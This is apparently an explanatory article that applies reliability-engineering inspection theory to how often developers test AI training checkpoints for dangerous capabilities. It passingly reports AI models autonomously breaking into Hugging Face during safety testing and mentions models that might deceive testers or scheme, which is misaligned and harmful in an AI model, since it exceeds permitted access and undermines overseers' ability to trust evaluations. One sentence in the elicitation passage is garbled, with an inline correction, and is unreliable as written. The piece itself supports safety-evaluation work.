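# Optimal inspection scheduling from reliability engineering applied to AI capability evaluation

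## The inspection problem and its counterpart in AI training

Reliability engineering is the study of how equipment fails and how to keep it working at a reasonable cost. One of its older problems is how often to test equipment that sits idle until an emergency, such as a backup generator or a stored missile, since it can break without anyone noticing. Engineers and mathematicians have worked out optimal schedules for many versions of this problem since the 1960s. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. A model may acquire a dangerous ability partway through its training, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon, and nobody knows until somebody tests for it. Inspection theory could help developers decide how to space those tests, though its assumptions only partly fit AI.

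### A generator that could not start

In May 2018 the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois was shut down for refuelling. Nuclear plants keep diesel generators on standby in case they lose outside power, and the generators need compressed air to start. After maintenance on May 9, workers left the two air supply valves for one generator closed. A supervisor who thought the restoration was complete declared the generator available early on May 11. On May 14 the staff took a second generator out of service for planned work, relying on the first. A worker on a routine round noticed the closed valves on May 17. A special inspection by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2018) found that the first generator had been unable to start for more than six days without the operator's knowledge. For over three of those days, a loss of outside power would have immediately blacked out the station.

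This was a hidden failure, meaning a failure that nobody notices until an inspection reveals it. A former refinery engineer, in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), uses tyres to explain the idea: a driver notices a flat tyre on the road immediately, but may not discover a flat spare until the day it is needed. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on AI risk.)

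More frequent checks would shorten the time a failure stays hidden, but every check costs money. *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit* (Nakagawa, 1980) illustrates the trade-off with a generator that has a mean life of 2,000 hours. Each check costs $3, each repair costs $30, and the mains supply fails about six times a year. If a power cut while the generator is dead costs $150, the cheapest plan is to check every 439 hours, or about 18 days. If it costs $350, the cheapest plan is to check every 330 hours, or about 14 days, so the interval is only a quarter shorter even though the cost of a power cut has more than doubled.

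### The quantities in the problem

Two quantities describe the failure. The survival probability, S(t), is the probability that no failure has happened by time t. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that the failure happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Each determines the other:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

With a constant hazard of 1% per day, for example, S(t) is about 74% after 30 days and 37% after 100. Equipment that wears out has a rising hazard.

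The inspection cost, c1, is the cost of one inspection, and the delay cost, c2, is the loss per unit of time between a failure and its detection. This notation is standard and appears in *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Toshio Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*. Suppose a machine fails on day 95. An owner who checks every 30 days finds out on day 120 and pays for four checks and 25 days of delay, or 4c1 + 25c2. An owner who checks every 10 days finds out on day 100 and pays 10c1 + 5c2. The second owner pays less if a day of delay costs more than 0.3 times as much as a check.

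Nobody knows the failure date in advance, so the theory averages over all possible dates. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* defines the best schedule as the one with the lowest expected sum of checking costs and losses from undetected failure. A schedule can be described by an inspection interval, T, which is the time between inspections, or by an inspection density, n(t), which is the number of inspections per unit of time around time t. The density is convenient when the best spacing changes as the equipment ages.

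A broken idle generator does harm only if the power fails in the meantime. In Nakagawa's example, a power cut comes once every 1,460 hours on average and costs $150 if the generator is broken, so each hour of hidden failure has an expected cost of about ten cents. At Clinton, this expected cost was lower while the second generator could still run, and it jumped on May 14. Treating the delay cost as a single constant c2 is therefore a simplification even for generators.

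For simplicity, the standard theory also assumes that a check always finds a failure, takes no time and does not change the hazard rate, and that replacement follows immediately. The first assumption did not hold at Clinton. According to Lochbaum (2018), in *Clinton Power Station*, five workers entered the generator's room a total of twelve times while the generator was disabled, specifically to confirm that all was well, and missed two air gauges that read zero.

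### What a developer tests, and when

The behaviour of a modern AI model depends on billions of numbers called parameters. A training run is the long computation that sets them. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, across an enormous collection of writing. Reinforcement learning typically follows. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training process strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters partway through training. Testers can examine a checkpoint on separate machines while the run continues.

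A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would raise the risk of severe harm. The usual subjects include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and autonomous AI research, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Developers specify a capability threshold in advance, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy one of these weapons. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends translating each threshold into a score on a test. The crossing is the moment in training when a model's capability first meets or exceeds the threshold.

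A model's answers to plain questions often understate its abilities, so testers use prompting, tools and extra training to draw out what it can do, a process called elicitation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists full elicitation and a stated timing for evaluations among the common elements.

Developers also need a way to measure training progress. Raw compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a run, does not account for better algorithms, which achieve more with the same number of operations. Some developers therefore use effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for algorithmic efficiency. If a new algorithm is twice as efficient as the old one, each operation counts double.

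### The correspondence, term by term

| Inspection theory | AI training |
|---|---|
| Equipment on standby | Model in training |
| Hidden failure | Crossing |
| Inspection | Dangerous-capability evaluation of a checkpoint |
| Inspection cost, c1 | Compute, staff and outside experts for one evaluation, plus any pause in training |
| Undetected downtime | Training or internal use above the threshold before anyone knows |
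| Delay cost, c2 | Expected harm per unit of that time |
| Repair or replacement | Added safeguards, or a pause |

The inspection cost is substantial. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that mostly automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and that fuller tests of models near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes security tests that are becoming prohibitively expensive because of the compute they use. Whether c1 also includes an idle training cluster depends on how the developer runs the test. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post from the testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that testers can study checkpoints while training continues. That lowers c1, but the result of a two-week evaluation then describes a model that is already two weeks old, and the standard theory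 assumes there is no such lag.

For some capabilities, a crossing may do very little harm before release. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide access to the model, so the Frontier Model Forum considers it reasonable to test for this closer to release. It says three other risks could arise during development: a model might act autonomously in unexpected ways, it might be able to deceive its testers, or a sophisticated adversary might steal its parameters. The first happened in July 2026, according to Axios, when OpenAI's models autonomously broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. So c2 probably differs a great deal between capabilities, and a developer may need a different schedule for each.

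### Where the match is loose

Unlike a generator breakdown, which the owner tries to prevent, a crossing is a gain in ability, often one the developer is paying for. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this as a fundamental concern about Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme against its developer. Some of the underlying abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to add them. The hazard rate therefore depends on the developer's plans, and historical failure records like those for diesel engines would be a poor guide to it even if they existed for AI.

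Reliability theory has a closer match for a threshold crossing than the dead generator. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2007) reviews models in which an item's condition changes gradually, often invisibly, and the item fails when that condition first reaches a set level. A skill that climbs towards a threshold fits this description well, and its hazard at the next step depends on its current level. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) defines the survival probability for a first crossing in this sense, and warns that treating each step as independent is often unrealistic. A test that returns a score therefore gives more information than one that returns only pass or fail. The developer could use the score to decide when to test again, which is called condition-based inspection because the measured state, rather than a fixed calendar, determines the next inspection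 date.

The two problems also differ in what happens after detection. In the standard theory, a working unit replaces the failed one and the cycle restarts. A model that has crossed a threshold normally keeps the ability, and the developer responds by restricting access, adding safeguards, improving security or pausing. Each threshold therefore has only one crossing that matters in a training run, so it is more natural to minimise the total cost up to detection than the average cost over endless cycles of failure and repair. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove that evaluating an AI system already in use has no gross value if the operator cannot act on what the evaluation reveals. The same logic should apply in training, so if a developer would carry on unchanged whatever the result, the optimal number of tests is zero, at least for this purpose.

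Elicitation creates what seems to me-free accounting terms the most awkward difference, because it makes the date of the failure itself uncertain.

*[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "Elicitation makes for the most awkward difference, because it leaves the date of the failure itself uncertain."]*

A generator either starts or does not, but a model's test result can depend on how it is tested. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with later ones. Suppose testers cannot get a checkpoint over the threshold in March but succeed with the same checkpoint in June. The model has not changed, so by the June standard it had already crossed the threshold in March. A crossing date is therefore meaningful only relative to a stated level of elicitation, and reaching that level takes time. *Expanding External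 Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build new tests or rerun failed ones, so their elicitation can be shallow. A developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between many shallow tests and a few thorough ones. The standard theory leaves out this choice because it assumes perfect inspections.

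### The choice of clock

So far this section has measured time in days, but other units are possible. Lee and Whitmore allow for calendar time or some operational measure of wear, and *A Probabilistic Model for LCF* (2013), on fatigue cracks in metal parts, measures time in load cycles. Time in a training run could be measured, for example, in days, training tokens or doublings of effective compute.

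The choice matters because an even schedule on one clock is uneven on another. In a 128-day run that uses compute at a steady rate with unchanged algorithms, tests every 16 days are evenly spaced on the calendar. But effective compute doubles between the first two tests and grows by only about a fifth of a doubling between the last two. Tests at every doubling would instead fall on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, with none between the midpoint of the run and its end.

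Hazard rates also depend on the clock. If the hazard is constant per doubling, the hazard per day in this steady run falls in proportion to 1/t, because each doubling takes twice as long as the last. A hazard that is constant per day rises in proportion to t when measured per doubling. Which description is more accurate is an empirical question about how abilities appear. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) measures hazard per unit of capability instead of calendar time, and its hazard rises ninefold from the bottom of the capability scale to the top. These figures define an illustrative scenario and are not estimates from data.

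A developer who schedules inspections by doublings must convert the hazard, and may also need to convert the delay cost, because that cost may depend on calendar time. Theft of a model's parameters, or an accident during internal use, is a risk per day, however little training happens that day. The developer should therefore multiply the daily delay cost by the number of days a doubling takes. In the steady run above, a crossing early in the last doubling could go undetected for about two months, compared with about a day near the start of the run.

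### Work that joins the two fields

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full application of classical inspection theory to a training run, which would specify a hazard rate for the crossing and costs for testing and delay, then derive a schedule from them. Several authors have used parts of the theory. Zhang and Esposito come closest. They derive an optimal interval between evaluations from the theory of industrial quality control, but their AI agent is already conducting job interviews, and its reliability can drift in either direction. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) uses survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, to study how far AI progresses before testers detect a crossing.

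Other work applies reliability ideas to what an AI system does within a single task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) takes inspiration from inspection-interval research to decide when people should confirm an agent's steps, *The Critical Horizon* (2026) places inspections along a chain of reasoning, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines whether an agent's hazard of failing rises as a task goes on. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, instead proposed a schedule for training runs, in which the intervals between tests shorten exponentially once a run passes 10²² operations. The proposal is based on concern about sudden jumps in ability rather than a calculation of costs and hazards.

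## Evenly spaced inspections when the risk is constant

Much of inspection theory builds on one model, whose cost formula Barlow and Hunter proposed in 1960. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan (1963) showed how to compute the cheapest schedule for a broad class of failure patterns. In the simplest case, where the risk of failure is constant, the model gives a short formula for the best interval between inspections. The formula tolerates fairly large errors in its inputs, but one of those inputs is the cost of undetected failure, which is hard to set when the harm would be a single disaster.

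### The model

Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection Policies: Comparisons and Modifications*, state most of the assumptions, and Munford (1976), in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure*, adds that a failed system stays failed until someone repairs it. Together they come to this:

- The system works at time zero. The planner knows the probability distribution of its failure time, though not the failure time itself.
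- The failure is hidden, and inspections are instantaneous, always correct and harmless to the system.
- The only costs are c1 for each inspection and c2 for each unit of delay.
- The process ends when an inspection finds the failure.

If the system fails at time t, and the nth inspection finds the failure at time xₙ, the total cost is

c1·n + c2·(xₙ − t)

The best schedule minimises the expected value of this sum. The assumption that the process ends at detection suits a training run, but the assumption that the distribution is known is much harder to justify.

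The simplest distribution has a constant hazard rate, λ, and an average wait of 1/λ before the failure. A system with this distribution does not age, so after a clean inspection its chance of failing within any given time is the same as it was at the start. The best wait before the next inspection is therefore always the same, and the best schedule is evenly spaced. Munford notes that no other distribution has this property.

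Engineers assume a constant hazard for two reasons. One is that accidental damage may occur at random, whatever the age of the equipment. The other is a theorem by Drenick (1960), which shows that a machine with many independent parts breaks down at a roughly constant rate after long service, provided that any part's failure stops the machine and the owner replaces that part immediately. Neither reason carries over well to a training run, where nobody replaces worn parts and the model changes every day. A constant hazard for a crossing is better treated as a starting assumption for a developer who has no idea which part of the run is most dangerous, and if the hazard is not constant, the inspections should be unevenly spaced.

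### The square-root rule

Suppose a developer tests a model every T days. The crossing arrives after 1/λ days on average, so there are about 1/(λT) tests before it. It can fall anywhere between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for about half an interval. The expected cost is therefore roughly

c1/(λT) + c2·T/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −c1/(λT²) + c2/2, equals zero, which gives

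T = √(2c1/(λc2))

At this interval the two terms are equal, so a developer that follows the rule spends about as much on tests as it expects to lose through late detection.

The optimal interval is proportional to the square root of the cost of a test, so it changes by a smaller percentage than the cost does. If the cost falls to a quarter, the developer should test twice as often. It then spends half as much on tests as before, and the expected loss from delay also halves.

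The chapter *Inspection Policies* in Toshio Nakagawa's *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* (2005) points out that the rule has the same form as the classical formula for how often a shop should reorder stock. Each order has a fixed cost, as each inspection does. Larger, less frequent orders mean more stock in storage. On average the shop holds half an order, just as a failure goes undetected for half an interval. The hazard rate takes the place of customer demand.

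The derivation above cut two corners. It left out part of the cost of the test that finds the crossing, and it treated all moments between two tests as equally likely, although a crossing is slightly more likely to come early in an interval than late. The exact calculation starts from the chance that the developer needs more than k tests, which is e^(−λkT). Adding these chances over all k gives an expected 1/(1 − e^(−λT)) tests. Detection comes T days after the start for each test, so the expected cost is

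(c1 + c2T)/(1 − e^(−λT)) − c2/λ

and the best interval satisfies

e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λc1/c2

This equation has no simple algebraic solution, but a computer can solve it quickly. When λT is small, e^(λT) is close to 1 + λT + (λT)²/2, and the equation reduces to the square-root rule. Munford also shows that, at the exact optimum, the expected cost equals the cost of one inspection plus the delay cost of one full interval, or c1 + c2T.

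### A worked example

If the hazard is 1% per day (λ = 0.01) and one evaluation costs as much as two days of undetected crossing (c1/c2 = 2 days), the rule gives an interval of √(2 × 2/0.01) = √400 = 20 days. *Inspection Policies* tabulates the exact answer as 19.4 days.

The rule always gives a slightly longer interval than the exact answer, and the gap widens as tests become more expensive. When c1/c2 is 10 days, the rule gives 44.7 days and the exact answer is 41.6. This difference is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

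The table shows the expected cost of several intervals in the original example. The unit is the cost of one day of undetected crossing.

| Interval | Cost of tests | Cost of delay | Approximate total | Exact total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 | 43.5 |
| 10 days | 20 | 5 | 25 | 26.1 |
| 20 days | 10 | 10 | 20 | 21.4 |
| 40 days | 5 | 20 | 25 | 27.4 |
| 80 days | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 | 48.9 |

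Testing twice as often as the rule recommends, or half as often, raises the approximate cost by only 25%. An interval r times as long as the best one multiplies the approximate cost by (r + 1/r)/2. An interval 50% too long adds about 8%, and one 10% too long adds less than half a percent.

This flatness matters for AI because nobody knows λ precisely. Suppose the true hazard is 1% per day, but a developer believes it is 0.25%. The rule then gives an interval of 40 days instead of the optimal 20, which raises the cost by about a quarter. A fourfold error in c1 or c2 has the same effect. Estimates of λ, c1 and c2 that are each within about a factor of two may well be good enough, provided the errors do not all push the interval in the same direction.

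Larger errors raise the expected cost much more. If the estimates of λ and c2 are both a quarter of their true values, the interval is four times too long and the expected cost more than doubles. It seems quite possible to misjudge the harm from a dangerous capability by a factor of a hundred. If the developer in the example sets c2 at a hundredth of its true value and uses the exact condition, it will test about every 150 days instead of every 19, and the true expected cost will be about four and a half times the minimum.

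### Losses that do not grow steadily

In the model, each day of delay adds the same loss, which simplifies the math. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives an explicit formula for this case. But the loss from an undetected crossing could grow unevenly in several ways.

One comes from not knowing when the failure began. Munford considers a factory machine that starts making faulty parts. When an inspection finds the fault, the owner may have to scrap or rework everything made since the last good inspection, including parts made before the fault. The charge then covers the whole interval instead of, on average, half of it, which has the same effect as doubling c2. In the example above, the best interval drops from 20 days to about 14. A developer would be in the same position if it had to review all the code a model had written since its last clean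 test whenever it found a crossing.

The daily loss might also rise with time, since a model that has crossed a threshold usually keeps improving. *A Note on Checking Schedules with Finite Horizon* (Viscolani, 1991) formulates the problem for any loss that increases with the delay. If the loss grows with the square of the delay but matches the original example at 20 days, the best interval is about 18 days. This change of shape therefore has little effect if the loss at typical delays is about right.

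The loss can also grow in proportion to the delay up to a limit and then stay constant, as in *Suboptimal Poisson checking processes with a bounded loss function* (1997). This could describe the theft of a model's parameters, because later detection may recover very little once a thief has a copy. If a thief would act within a day of the crossing, tests every 20 days would be in time in only about 1 case in 20, and a developer would probably do better to spend the money on security.

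### One irreversible event

Catastrophic harm would probably not accumulate day by day, which is the most serious objection to assuming a steadily growing loss. An AI model might exceed a capability threshold for weeks without doing damage before somebody uses it in an attack. Reliability models for standby and protective devices fit this pattern better because they assume that harm requires both an undetected failure and a triggering event, such as a power cut.

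Munford shows how this connects to the original model. Let D be the cost of the disaster, and let triggering events arrive at random, once every A days on average. If a failure stays hidden for d days, the expected loss is

D·(1 − e^(−d/A))

When d is much shorter than A, this is very close to D·d/A. The expected loss then grows linearly with delay, and c2 equals D/A.

If a trigger occurs every 1,000 days on average, for example, ten days of hidden failure carry a 0.995% chance of disaster, and the steady approximation gives 1%. Over 2,000 days the approximation fails, because it predicts two disasters when at most one can happen, with a probability of 86%. So the square-root rule still works reasonably well when tests are frequent and triggers are rare, but c2 now means the cost of a disaster multiplied by the daily chance of its trigger.

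That price can change the interval a lot. With a trigger every 1,000 days, the 20-day interval in the example corresponds to a disaster that costs as much as 500 evaluations. If the disaster costs as much as 50,000 evaluations, the rule gives an interval of two days. A thorough evaluation can take longer than that, so the assumption that tests are instantaneous fails badly here.

A single disaster also caps the loss, so inspections may not be worth their cost. In the original model they always are, because a failure that nobody finds eventually costs more than any number of inspections. Malinowski (2021), in *Optimal Maintenance Policy for a Technical System Subject to Hidden Faults*, studies the bounded case, using the example of a leaking gas tank that explodes if there is a spark nearby. In one version, leaks and damaging sparks each arrive about once every five months, an inspection costs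 5 units and a repair costs 15. Inspections are worthwhile only if an explosion costs more than 40 units, which is twice the combined cost of an inspection and a repair. If an explosion costs 30 units, the owner should wait for it to happen and then replace the tank. If it costs 150 units, Malinowski's equations give a best inspection interval of about 1.8 months. A catastrophe on the scale that developers worry about would easily exceed such a threshold, but a minor misuse risk might not.

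Malinowski assumes that triggers arrive independently of faults. This is sensible for a gas tank, since a leak does not cause sparks, but doubtful for AI. A more capable model is a more attractive target for thieves, and a model that acts autonomously could start the harmful event itself, as in the Hugging Face break-in. A developer who estimates the trigger rate from experience with weaker models could therefore set it far too low.

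### Limiting a probability instead

Engineers who design protective devices often limit the probability that a device is not working when it is needed, rather than put a cost on the disaster. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, explain the usual way to calculate this probability for industrial safety systems, such as a valve that stops a storage tank from overflowing. They recommend this measure for systems that are needed less than once a year.

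With a constant hazard, the probability that the device fails in a given interval is about λT. If it fails, it stays failed for half the interval on average. The average undetected fraction, the share of time that the device is dead without anyone knowing, is therefore about λT/2. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component that fails on average twice in a million hours and that operators test once a year. On average, about 56 tests would pass before one found a failure, and the undetected fraction would be just under 1%.

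The AI counterpart is the probability, averaged over the time between tests, that a model whose last test was clean has already crossed the threshold. If the hazard is 1% per day, keeping this average to 5% requires λT/2 = 0.05, so the interval T is about 10 days. The cost-minimising interval of 20 days gives an average probability of about 9%.

The 5% limit applies to an average, and the probability just before each test is nearly twice as high. A developer that wants to stay below 5% at every moment has to test about every five days. The chance of a disaster is a separate quantity that also depends on how often triggers occur. With tests every 10 days, a crossing stays hidden for about five days on average, so if triggers come once every 1,000 days, the chance that one arrives before detection is about 0.5%.

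Nakagawa derives both the cheapest inspection interval for a standby generator and the longest interval that keeps the probability of a dead generator during a power cut below a chosen limit. The difference matters for AI because the cost of a test has no effect on the schedule under a probability limit. A developer with very cheap automated tests would test only often enough to meet the 5% limit, even if it could halve the risk for almost nothing, and one with very expensive tests would have to meet the same limit regardless of the expense.

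An error in the hazard rate also matters more when a probability limit sets the interval. The interval that meets the limit is proportional to 1/λ, while the cost-minimising interval is proportional to 1/√λ. If a developer tests every 10 days because it believes the hazard is 1% per day, and the true figure is 4%, the average undetected fraction is about 18% instead of 5%. The flat optimum does not help here, because the developer has exceeded the level of risk it promised.

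Owners of large fleets can at least discover such a mistake. Procedures developed for the US Federal Railroad Administration set inspection intervals so that, with a stated level of confidence, no more than a given percentage of the units in service have failed. If a railway inspects a thousand units and finds far more failures than it expected, it knows its estimate of the failure rate was wrong. A developer with one training run sees at most one crossing per threshold, which is very little evidence about whether 5% was accurate.

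A third criterion, from the early years of the field, is readiness per dollar. *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures* (Kamins, 1960) looks for the inspection interval that maximizes it for military systems. This criterion also avoids pricing a failure on the day of an attack, but the interval with the best ratio of readiness to cost could still leave too little readiness.

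### Who supplies the delay cost

Inspection theory takes c2 as an input and has no method for deriving it. Malinowski likewise lists the cost of damage, and the probability that a trigger causes it, among the data the model's user must already have. The owner of a factory machine can find the figure in the accounts, but for a dangerous capability it depends on how likely the capability is to cause harm and how much weight to give that harm, including deaths.

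A developer who sets a probability limit still makes this judgement implicitly. Solving the square-root rule for the delay cost gives the value that would justify any chosen interval, c2 = 2c1/(λT²). In the example, a developer who limits the undetected fraction to 5%, and so tests every 10 days, acts as if a day of undetected crossing cost as much as two evaluations. The original 20-day schedule implies a cost of half an evaluation per day. Outsiders can use this calculation to question a published schedule. With an estimate of the hazard and the price of a test, they can work out roughly how little harm the developer must expect from each day of undetected crossing for its interval to make sense.

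The developer pays c1 itself, but much of the harm behind c2 would fall on other people. If it counts only its own losses, it will choose too long an interval, even if it applies the formula correctly and its forecasts are accurate. The hundredfold understatement in the earlier example could arise this way. So there is a good case for having a government, or another body that represents the people at risk, set c2 or the probability limit, while the developer supplies the cost of a test.

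## Schedules for a changing or unknown risk and a run of fixed length

Evenly spaced tests are optimal only if the hazard of a crossing is constant. If the hazard rises during training, the gaps between tests should shrink, and if it falls they should lengthen. Usually the developer does not know the hazard, so each clean test is some evidence that it is low and a reason to wait longer before the next test. When the developer believes the hazard is rising but does not know how high it is, the reason to shorten the gaps conflicts with the reason to lengthen them after each clean test.

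### The best dates for a known hazard

Let T(k) be the date of the kth test, with T(0) = 0. The failure distribution, F(t) = 1 − S(t), is the probability that the crossing has happened by time t. Its density, f(t), gives the chance of a crossing on a particular day as seen from the start of the run. The hazard rate is f(t)/S(t).

Suppose a developer postpones test k by a short time δ. A crossing since the previous test then stays hidden for δ longer, at an expected cost of

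c2·δ·[F(T(k)) − F(T(k−1))]

But a crossing just after the old date of test k now comes to light at that test, and not at test k+1. The chance of this is f(T(k))·δ, and it saves one test and almost a full interval of delay, or c1 + c2·[T(k+1) − T(k)]. At the best date the loss and the saving are equal, so

T(k+1) − T(k) = [F(T(k)) − F(T(k−1))]/f(T(k)) − c1/c2

This is the recurrence of Barlow, Hunter and Proschan (1963). Any two consecutive dates determine the next one.

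A flat density, in which a crossing is equally likely on every date in a fixed period, shows why gaps shrink when the hazard rises. The hazard rises in this case because a crossing that has not happened yet must fall in the shrinking time that remains. With a flat density, the fraction in the recurrence equals the interval that has just ended, so each gap is shorter than the last by c1/c2. With a constant hazard, the density declines over time, which makes the fraction longer than the last interval by exactly c1/c2, so the gaps stay equal. With a rising hazard, the density declines more slowly than this, or grows, so the gaps shrink.

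The proof requires the logarithm of the density to be concave, which is a slightly stronger condition than a rising hazard. The normal distribution meets this condition. The Weibull distribution, a standard model in which the hazard is proportional to a power of time, also meets it, provided the hazard does not fall. For densities that fail the condition, Munford wrote in 1976 that no theory existed for calculating the optimal schedule.

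The recurrence does not determine the first test date. The usual first guess is the date by which the expected cost of delay equals the cost of one test. The planner computes the later dates from this guess, moves it earlier if any gap between tests is longer than the one before or later if any gap is negative, and then recomputes the schedule.

Small errors in the first inspection time grow quickly over later inspections. In an example by Kaio and Osaki, moving the first inspection from time 122.89 to 122.94 shifts the twelfth from 817 to 841. This hardly matters, because the expected costs of the two schedules differ by only about 0.1%.

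### Two simpler rules

Keller, in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, avoided the search for a first date by treating inspections as so frequent that a smooth density, n(t), describes them. Around time t the gap between tests is 1/n(t), and a crossing stays hidden for about half of that. As long as no crossing has happened, the developer therefore pays c1·n(t) per day for tests and expects to lose c2·h(t)/(2n(t)) per day through late detection. The sum is smallest where its derivative, c1 − c2·h(t)/(2n(t)²), is zero, which gives

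n(t) = √(c2·h(t)/(2c1))

The gap at time t is then √(2c1/(c2·h(t))), which is the square-root rule with the current hazard in place of a constant one. If the hazard quadruples, the gap halves. The first test takes place when the area under n(t) reaches one, the second when it reaches two, and so on. Keller originally proposed waiting 1/n(t) after each test, but Munford points out that this fails if the hazard starts at zero, because the first wait would be infinite.

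Munford and A. K. Shahani proposed a different rule, which sets the test dates so that the probability of failure in each interval, given no earlier failure, is the same value, p. The survival probability at the kth test is then (1 − p)ᵏ, and the expected number of tests until detection is 1/p, or ten if p is 10%. The planner can calculate the p that minimises the expected cost. If c1 and c2 are unknown, Munford suggests comparing the average number of tests with the average delay at several values of p and picking a reasonable balance. This could suit a developer that is unwilling to put a figure on the cost of delay.

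The equal-probability rule makes the gap between inspections roughly proportional to 1/h(t), while Keller's density makes it proportional to 1/√h(t), so the equal-probability rule changes the gap too much when the hazard changes. In an example from Nakagawa's *Inspection Policies*, where the hazard rises in proportion to time, the optimal first inspection is at time 206. Keller's density gives 178, and the equal-probability rule gives 246. By the fourteenth inspection the equal-probability rule is much too early, at 921 against an optimal 1,026, while Keller's density gives 1,033.

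These differences in dates have little effect on cost. Kaio and Osaki compared the rules for a gamma distribution with an average life of 200 time units and a hazard that rises from zero and levels off. In their comparison, an inspection costs as much as 20 time units of delay.

| Method | Expected cost | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal recurrence | 95.11 | – |
| Recurrence computed backwards from a late date | 95.13 | 0.03% |
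| Equal probability per interval | 95.39 | 0.3% |
| Keller's density | 95.54 | 0.5% |

They recommend the density method because it is quick to calculate and works for any distribution, including those the optimal recurrence cannot handle. Their follow-up, *Comparison of inspection policies* (1989), found no significant differences for Weibull distributions either.

Ignoring the change in the hazard altogether can cost much more. Munford calculated the cost of the best evenly spaced schedule for a range of Weibull distributions. In a typical case, this schedule costs about 12% more than the optimum if the hazard rises in proportion to time, and 42% more if it rises with the cube of time. The equal-probability rule costs within about 1.5% of the optimum for both hazards. A developer that expects a steep rise should therefore not space its evaluations evenly, but it has little reason to look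 for the exact optimum.

### A run of 100 days

The schedules so far continue until an inspection finds a failure. But a training run has a planned end, and the crossing may never happen. Nakagawa's *Inspection Policies* covers this case and requires an inspection on the last day, which matches the common practice of testing a finished model before release.

In the main example, the period is 100 days and a test costs as much as two days of undetected failure. The failure time has a Weibull distribution with a mean of 100 days and a shape parameter of 2, so the hazard rises in proportion to time. If crossings in a training run followed this distribution, the hazard would be zero at the start and about 1.6% per day at the end, and the chance of no crossing during the run would be about 46%.

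Nakagawa's cost figures include the expected time before failure within the 100 days, which is about 79.0 days for every plan. The table below subtracts this constant, leaving only the costs of tests and undetected time. Costs are measured in units of the cost of one day of undetected crossing.

| Number of tests | Best dates (days) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 64.1, 100 | 14.6 |
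| 3 | 50.9, 77.1, 100 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 44.1, 66.0, 84.0, 100 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 40.3, 60.0, 75.4, 88.6, 100 | 12.5 |

The four-test plan saves almost half of the cost that the developer can control, compared with a single final test. The saving appears to be only 11% if the constant is included.

Most of the benefit comes from the first additional test. A test on day 64 costs 2. There is a 28% chance that a crossing has happened by then, in which case the developer avoids 36 days of delay and the final test, saving 38 in total. The expected saving is about 10.4, or five times the cost of the test. By the same calculation, adding an early test on day t to any plan that has only a final one is worthwhile if F(t)·[c1 + c2·(L − t)] exceeds c1, where L is the length of the run.

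The best plan waits almost half the run before the first test, then spaces the remaining tests 22, 18 and 16 days apart. Keller's density, scaled to put the last of four tests on day 100, gives days 39.7, 63.0, 82.5 and 100, and its cost is only about 0.5% higher than the best plan's. Four evenly spaced tests would have a cost of 13.3, which is 9% higher than the best plan's.

If the hazard is a constant 1% per day instead, Nakagawa's method is to calculate the best interval for an unlimited period, 19.4 days, and count how many times it fits into the run. It fits five times with a little left over, so the candidates are five or six evenly spaced tests, and five is better. In a 50-day run the best plan has three tests.

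A developer may not know which of these two hazards is closer to the truth. Using the five even tests when the hazard is rising costs about 12% more than the best plan. Using the four-test plan when the hazard is constant costs about 21% more, mainly because an early crossing can go undetected until day 44. This agrees with a more general result from Munford, who examined 10% errors in the parameters of a Weibull distribution and concluded that underestimating how steeply the hazard rises is safer than overestimating it. A developer who expects a rising hazard but has doubts should therefore probably test somewhat earlier than the formula recommends.

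### When gaps should lengthen

A rising hazard seems natural for a training run, since the model becomes more capable as the run goes on. But if the chance of a crossing is the same for each doubling of compute, the hazard per day in a run with a steady compute rate falls over time and equals

h(t) = α/t

for some constant α. The chance of a crossing in each doubling is then 1 − 2^(−α).

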